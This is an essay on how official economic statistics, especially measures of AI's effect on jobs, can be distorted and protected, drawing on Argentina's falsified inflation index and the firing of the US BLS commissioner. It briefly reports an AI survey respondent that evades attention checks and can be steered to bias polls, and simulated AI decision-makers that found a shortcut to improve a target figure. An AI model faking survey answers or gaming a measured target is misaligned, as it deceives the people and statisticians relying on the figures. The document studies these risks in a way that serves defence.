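The government could also ask employers directly. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor each quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many vacated posts they had left unfilled because of it. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

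New York State took a smaller step in March 2025, when it began asking employers whether automation was a reason for mass layoffs. The question is on the notices they must file before such layoffs. In the first few months, no employer answered yes. The question covers only mass layoffs, so it would miss the firm with 80 analysts.

The Senate bill would count unfilled posts, which is an improvement, but a new company that uses AI and employs 10 people, where an older rival needed 50, has none to report.

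Even an honest employer may not know how many of its job cuts were caused by AI. Suppose a company introduces AI, loses some customers and cuts 100 jobs, all of which it reports as lost to AI. If similar companies that didn't adopt AI cut 80 jobs each over the same period, AI probably caused about 20 of the 100 cuts.

That comparison requires linking the reports to payroll or tax records for every firm, including those that report nothing. Much of the data already exists, because employers send the states each worker's earnings every quarter for unemployment insurance, and the Census Bureau uses these records for research. Researchers would need secure access, and under American law the Bureau of Labor Statistics has much less access to federal tax data than the Census Bureau does.

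The biggest gap is that most states don't ask for a worker's occupation in these quarterly reports. Asking for it would give employers more paperwork, but statisticians could then repeat the ADP study for nearly every employer in the country, including the start-ups that the study leaves out.

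## Who could distort the figures?

Adding occupations to employers' quarterly reports would help only if employers reported them honestly and the government published the results. Figures that show people losing out embarrass ministers, and they cost somebody money once taxes or benefits depend on them. Some distortion is deliberate, but some is a side effect of tax planning or of an agency that can no longer afford to do its work properly.

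### Political interference

Argentina's inflation passed 12 percent in 2006. In January 2007 the government took direct control of the national statistics institute, INDEC, and fired the people responsible for the consumer price index. Cavallo (2013), in *Online and official price indexes*, checked the official figures against prices that software collected daily from supermarket websites. Between October 2007 and March 2011, online prices rose by an average of 20.14 percent a year, while the official index for the same kinds of goods rose by 8.38 percent a year.

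To show that online prices were reliable, Cavallo used the same approach in four other countries. Inflation in Chile was 3.00 percent online and 3.19 percent in the official data, and in Venezuela it was 27.43 and 29.38 percent. The two measures differed substantially only in Argentina. Prices from a second Argentine supermarket showed a similar gap, as did a basket of 45 basic foods, which rose by 91 percent online and 31 percent in the official data.

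Cavallo could reproduce the official series quite closely by taking a third of the inflation he observed. He infers that someone was probably changing the total at the end of the process, when only a handful of people see it, because falsifying thousands of separate prices would have been much harder.

The false index also distorted other statistics. When calculated with online prices, the poverty rate in early 2011 was 25.9 percent instead of 9.9 percent. Economic growth could have been as low as 0.5 percent while the government reported 10 percent.

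The price index that INDEC used to calculate real GDP also understated inflation, but the government falsified it less than the consumer price index. Cavallo points out that hardly anyone follows the GDP price index, and that using the consumer price index instead would have produced growth rates too high to believe. If a government promoted another measure alongside GDP, more people would watch it, and falsifying it would become more tempting.

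Exposure didn't stop the falsification. In February 2011 the government threatened large fines and prison for economists who published their own inflation estimates. One consultancy stopped publishing and blamed "unjust persecution", according to GlobalCapital's *ARGENTINA*. INDEC kept producing the falsified index until December 2015, almost nine years after the takeover, according to Cavallo and Bertolotto's *Serie completa de inflación de Argentina de 1943 a 2016* (2016). The makers of the online index could collect prices from abroad, which let them keep publishing it on their website, Inflación Verdadera, until February 2018.

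In the United States, the president attacked the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), but nobody has shown that its numbers are false. On 1 August 2025, BLS cut its estimates of job growth in May and June by a combined 258,000. President Trump fired its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and called the figures "rigged". His administration has never produced evidence for this. *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026) examined 482 monthly job reports since 1985 and found 27 with larger revisions.

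BLS has kept publishing bad news since then. In February 2026 it cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, according to Groundwork Collaborative's *Revised Data Paints a Grim Picture of 2025 Jobs Market* (2026). In December it reported that employers had shed 6,000 jobs in November and cut its figures for the two previous months by another 78,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Trump first chose a critic of the agency to replace McEntarfer, but withdrew the nomination. In August 2026 the Senate voted 51 to 47 to confirm Brett Matsumoto, who had worked at BLS since 2015, according to Mutikani's *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (2026).

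Losing trust in statistics can be expensive even if nobody distorts the data. Bloom and colleagues estimated that McEntarfer's firing cost about $20 billion in lost output, or $25 for every dollar of the BLS budget. They used an index of how often newspapers mention uncertainty about economic policy, which rose from 251 to 378 in a week. After adjusting for the job revisions, they attributed 19 percent of the rise to the firing, because that share of news articles about uncertainty also mentioned McEntarfer or BLS. They then calculated the lost output from earlier estimates of how uncertainty affects production.

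The estimate is very rough. Another way of counting the articles gives $73 billion, and a burst of news coverage may not change what firms do. Erica Groshen, who co-wrote the paper, also used to run BLS. But the estimated cost could be many times smaller and still exceed the cost of protecting the agency.

### Neglect

A government can also lose a statistic by not paying for it. *2026 Midyear Update* (Pierson, Bowen and colleagues, 2026) reports that by July 2026, BLS had a fifth fewer staff than in 2024, and its budget was a fifth smaller than in 2009 after inflation. BEA had also lost about a fifth of its staff. It had already dropped its digital economy account, its closest equivalent to the AI accounts that Korinek and McKelvey want.

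The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) could not produce an unemployment rate for October 2025 because of the 43-day government shutdown, the first time in its history that it had missed a month. It also couldn't publish monthly inflation rates for October or November. BLS had started to collect fewer prices even before the shutdown. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) reports that BLS suspended collection for roughly 15 percent of the consumer price sample in 72 areas.

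Fewer people are answering surveys as well. Groshen (2026) reports that participation in the monthly household survey fell from 88 percent in 2015 to 68 percent. It reached a record low of 64 percent in November 2025. The resulting error in an average, before any correction, is

error = (1 − response rate) × (respondents' average − non-respondents' average)

Suppose the unemployment rate is 4 percent among people who respond to a survey and 6 percent among those who don't. The survey then understates unemployment by 0.24 percentage points if 88 percent of people respond, and by 0.72 points if 64 percent do. Statisticians can correct part of this error by giving more weight to the kinds of people who rarely respond. The correction fails if people stop responding because they have lost their jobs, since those who still respond won't resemble them.

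Neglect can also make interference easier. Small samples and late replies lead to bigger revisions, and a big revision was the pretext for firing McEntarfer.

### Pay that turns into profit

Tax planning can distort statistics without anybody intending it. Zidar and Zwick estimate that a third of the fall in the American labour share came from owners relabelling their pay as profit. If that fraction applies to the whole 11-point fall since 2000, relabelling accounts for nearly 4 points of it.

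Pay can also turn into capital gains. Suppose an AI start-up pays an engineer a salary of $150,000 instead of the $400,000 it would otherwise have to pay, and makes up the difference with shares. It gives her the shares at the outset, when they are worth almost nothing, and they later gain $250,000. Recorded labour income is then $250,000 lower and the company's recorded profit is $250,000 higher. The national accounts don't count her $250,000 capital gain as income.

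Companies that move profits abroad raise the measured labour share at home. In a country with output of 100 and wages of 55, the labour share is 55 percent. If a company there pays 10 to its own foreign subsidiary for the use of an AI model, measured output falls to 90 and the labour share rises to 61 percent, although workers earn no more. In the country that receives the profits, measured output rises and the labour share falls, as happened in Ireland in 2015. Statisticians could detect these transfers by comparing a company's accounts in both countries, but few countries share such records.

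### Survey answers written by AI

Online surveys have relied on trick questions, called attention checks, to catch careless respondents and simple bots. In a 2025 experiment, the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI respondent that kept a consistent identity and remembered its earlier answers. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 standard attention checks. Westwood could also instruct it to push a poll towards a chosen result.

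A small share of false answers can hide a real change. If people's average life satisfaction is 7 out of 10 and 2 percent of responses come from software that always answers 10, the measured average rises by 0.06 points. That would hide the 0.05-point fall in the earlier example of widespread layoffs.

Surveys of what AI is worth to its users are even more sensitive to fake answers. If 5 percent of the 2,000 answers in the March 2026 GDP-B survey had come from software that refused every offer, the average value of a month of AI would have been about $143 instead of $124.50, and the yearly total $198 billion instead of $172 billion. An AI company that wanted to look indispensable could have produced that result with 100 fake respondents.

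Westwood's experiment shows that such fraud is possible but doesn't measure how common it is. Panels that anyone can join for money are the most vulnerable. A statistical office that draws its own sample of addresses is much safer because outsiders can't add respondents, though a household could still ask a chatbot to fill in the form. Groshen recommends internet reporting as one remedy for low response rates, so an office may have to accept some of this risk to get enough answers.

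### Improving the number instead of the condition

Officials can also change a statistic by acting on what it measures instead of falsifying the figures. While INDEC was publishing its false index, the Argentine government was pressing supermarkets to hold down the prices of selected goods. Cavallo's software found 597 products in the largest chain that were under such controls at some point. Each control lasted only a few weeks, and shops then raised the price faster to catch up. Over the whole period, the prices of controlled goods rose about as much as other prices.

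A government that wanted to hide the effects of AI could similarly lower the unemployment figure by moving laid-off programmers onto long training courses. Those who stopped looking for work would no longer count as unemployed, whether or not the courses led to jobs. Kandasamy's simulated decision-makers found a shortcut of this kind without being told to look for one.

Targeting is the hardest distortion to expose because the published figure is accurate. An outsider would have to find a related measure that the policy doesn't affect, such as the number of people in paid work.

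### Checking growth from space

Night-time light offers a way to test official figures from outside. Satellites record how bright each country is, and governments can't edit the pictures. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, asked whether the same increase in light goes with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. In simplified form, he estimated:

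log(GDP) = a × log(light) + b × log(light) × autocracy + other terms

The other terms allow for permanent differences between countries, events that affect every country in a given year, and autocracy itself. If b is zero, light and GDP are related in the same way everywhere. If instead 10 percent more light goes with 3 percent more reported GDP in democracies and 4 percent more in autocracies, the extra point is either exaggeration or a real difference in how autocracies grow.

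Martinez concludes that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent. True growth of 2 percent would therefore appear as 2.7 percent, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary, which gives the sample as 184 countries.

The best evidence that this is exaggeration is where and when the gap appears. In an earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez 2018), the gap was larger when growth was weak and in the year before an election. Among poor countries, it appeared only after their income passed the limit for cheap international loans, when they no longer had a reason to look poor. It showed up in investment and government spending, which rely on the government's own reports, but not in exports and imports, which trading partners also record, or in private consumption, which household surveys can check.

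Night-time light can't show that a particular country is lying in a particular year, or who receives the income. It may also become a poorer guide to output if more of GDP comes from data centres, which don't light up streets. *Measuring Quarterly Economic Growth from Outer Space* (Beyer, Hu and Yao, 2022) adapts the method to quarterly data, which would make it faster.

The same approach would work for other statistics. Researchers could compare the official labour share with payroll companies' records across many industries, and check whether the two diverge when a tax starts to depend on the official figure. A gap that opened just after the tax began would be suspicious, though a constant gap might only reflect different definitions.

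### Which measures bend most easily

A false price index would distort only the measures that are adjusted for inflation. An Argentine household whose income rose by 20 percent a year was only keeping up with prices, but by the official index its real income was growing by almost 11 percent a year. Real disposable income and any welfare-equivalent measure based on consumption would have shown the same false gain. The labour share and the income shares of rich and poor don't need a price index, because they divide one sum of money by another from the same period, and neither do time diaries or life-satisfaction surveys.

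The table gives a judgement of how exposed each measure is to the five kinds of distortion.

| Measure | Interference | Neglect | Relabelling | AI-written answers | Targeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional accounts | High | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Welfare-equivalent measures | High | Medium | Low | High for GDP-B | High |
| Time-use data | Low | Very high | Low | Low by phone, high online | Low |
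| Labour share | Medium | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Bargaining-power proxies | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Life satisfaction | Medium | Low | Low | High online | Medium |

**Distributional accounts** are easiest to distort through the rules for untaxed income. The dispute over the top 1 percent's share of income shows how much those rules matter. A minister who wanted inequality to look stable could appoint people who sincerely preferred rules that produce that result, without anyone falsifying records. Rival economists would notice, but only if they still had access to the data.

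Relabelling income distorts these accounts less than it distorts the labour share. If an owner takes $120,000 as profit instead of salary, the money still goes to the same household. The money disappears from BEA's version only if the owner leaves it in the company. If the government made these accounts a target, it could raise the measured income of the poorest fifth by paying hospitals more for the same treatment, because the accounts count Medicaid as income. Neglect is the more immediate danger. Fewer people answer the household survey behind the accounts each year, and BEA has a much smaller staff than it used to.

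With **welfare-equivalent measures**, a government could distort the result more through the weights than through the data. In the earlier example, lowering γ, the weight on inequality, from 1 to 0.4 turned the loss into a small gain. Economists would immediately notice if a government changed γ in a bad year, but they would have a weaker case against one that chose 0.4 at the start, because no correct value exists. Since the measure is a single index, a government could also offset losses in one part with easier gains in another. Relabelling income matters less here, because the formula uses consumption.

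**Time-use data** are hard to falsify, but the survey that collects them could easily be abolished. There is little incentive to distort the data, since respondents' answers don't affect their taxes and the results don't move markets. The coding rules would be the easiest part to manipulate. Officials could, for example, move job search from work to another category, but researchers can recode the individual diaries, which BLS publishes. The survey has few defenders outside universities, and it has already lost weeks of diaries to the shutdown. A researcher interviewed for Marketplace's *Latest time use survey shows Americans are spending more time at home* thought it could be a target for elimination under a proposed 8 percent cut to the BLS budget.

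The **labour share** is most vulnerable to business owners reporting their pay as profit, or the reverse. Tax researchers would notice, but probably several years later, once they had the tax returns. Political interference would be harder to hide, because BLS and the Commerce Department publish separate versions and a sudden gap between them would stand out.

Employers could distort the quit rate, one of the **bargaining-power proxies**, by pressing staff to resign instead of laying them off. Each forced resignation would then count as a sign of workers' strength. If quits rose but private data showed no rise in moves to new employers, that would suggest forced resignations, though it wouldn't correct the quit rate.

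**Life satisfaction** scores depend on how the question is worded and who answers it. The Chinese firm Horizon may have lowered the score in its survey just by adding a middle answer. A government could deliberately shift the score by changing the answer options, and Gallup's separate survey would be the most likely way to detect this. But people who fear their government may give the safe answer in both surveys.

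### What protects a statistic

**Legal independence** is weaker than it appears. Trump fired BLS Commissioner McEntarfer in the second year of her fixed four-year term. The American Statistical Association notes that BLS's own law contains no protections for its integrity. A more general 2018 law and the regulation that followed it require departments to leave statistical decisions to their statistical agencies. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the Census Bureau and BEA to stop using certain methods of protecting people's privacy. Pierson and colleagues think the order undermines those rules.

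Mutikani reports that the administration also plans to remove job protections from about 50,000 federal employees. Pierson and colleagues found that the first order, in June, covered about 8,000, including some statisticians in the White House budget office, but did not name any at BLS. Protecting the staff may matter more than protecting the commissioner. Matsumoto told senators that he would be the only political appointee at BLS, so anyone who wanted to falsify its figures would need career staff to help, or would have to replace them.

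Subscribing to the International Monetary Fund's data standard might discourage governments from exaggerating their figures. In a draft paper, Martinez found no sign of exaggeration in countries that subscribe, but that may be because honest governments are more willing to sign up.

**Methods fixed in advance** make a convenient change easier to spot. Matsumoto has promised that BLS will announce changes beforehand and publish the research behind them. Release times need similar rules. Revell (2026) reports in *BLS took steps to fix data release failures* that an inspector general wanted more safeguards after the agency released inflation and jobs data at improper times in 2024.

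But statisticians will have to change their methods as AI changes the economy, so a rule against changes would leave them measuring the wrong things. They could publish the old and new versions of a statistic together for several years. When data start to count as an asset, for example, readers would see how much of the fall in the labour share came from the new definition.

**Public microdata**, the anonymised records of individual people, let outsiders recalculate a total. If someone changed only the final figure, as Cavallo suspects happened in Argentina, recalculating it would expose the change. BLS recently suspended American researchers' use of its confidential files. The Commerce Department's order permits agencies to blur or withhold records but not to add random noise to them, so statisticians could end up releasing less. The records of the very rich, whose gains from AI are most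 in dispute, are the hardest to release because a founder worth $10 billion is easy to identify.

**A second producer of statistics**, outside government, gave Argentines a usable inflation rate when the official one was worthless. This worked best when the producer was beyond the government's reach, since the government could fine local consultancies. GlobalCapital reports that private indexes are costly, and that before 2007 nobody would pay for one because everyone trusted the official figure. A country that waits for a scandal before starting a private series will have no earlier private figures for comparison. The Economic Policy Institute, an American research organisation, already has a dashboard that checks official series against private ones. It shows, for instance, that job advertisements on Indeed closely follow the official count of vacancies.

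**Totals that must add up** limit how far anyone can falsify one figure alone. If BEA raised the poorest fifth's share of income, it would have to lower another group's. In Argentina, the price index behind GDP had followed consumer prices closely until 2006, so the gap that opened in 2007 suggested manipulation. An office could still divide a correct total wrongly among people, so this check does little to settle the dispute over untaxed income.

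### Private data as a check

Payroll companies have much of the information needed to check official figures on jobs and pay. ADP's records are detailed enough to show young workers in AI-exposed jobs falling behind, and a president can't fire ADP's managers. The company also has little obvious reason to make employment look better or worse than it is. But it could withdraw researchers' access if the results annoyed its customers, who are employers. Its records also cover only the firms that buy its services, so a change in which firms are customers can look like a change in the economy.

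AI companies have a much more direct interest in the figures. They know how people use their models, and studies of jobs and pay already rely on Anthropic's records of what people do with Claude. A company might want to show that its models save a lot of labour when it is selling to employers, and very little when a legislature is considering a tax on AI. It also decides what counts as handing over a task and what counts as working with the model. A finding that goes against the company's interest is therefore more believable than one that supports it, but because the company can benefit from either high or low figures, outsiders can't always tell which findings go against its interest.

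A law could take these choices away from the companies by requiring every large AI company to give a statistical office the same records in the same categories, under the confidentiality rules that cover tax returns. The office could compare the companies' records with one another and with the Census Bureau's survey of workers. If the companies reported far more or far less automation than workers did, the office would know where to send auditors.

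But private data can't replace official statistics. Pierson and colleagues cite an early 2026 survey of more than 500 users of federal data, who overwhelmingly found the alternatives inadequate. Private producers also depend on official statistics. Cavallo needed Argentina's official spending weights to turn supermarket prices into an index, and he could show that his method worked only by comparing its results with honest official statistics in Chile and elsewhere. A government should therefore start collecting private payroll and AI records while its own figures are still reliable, so that statisticians can learn how far the two normally differ.
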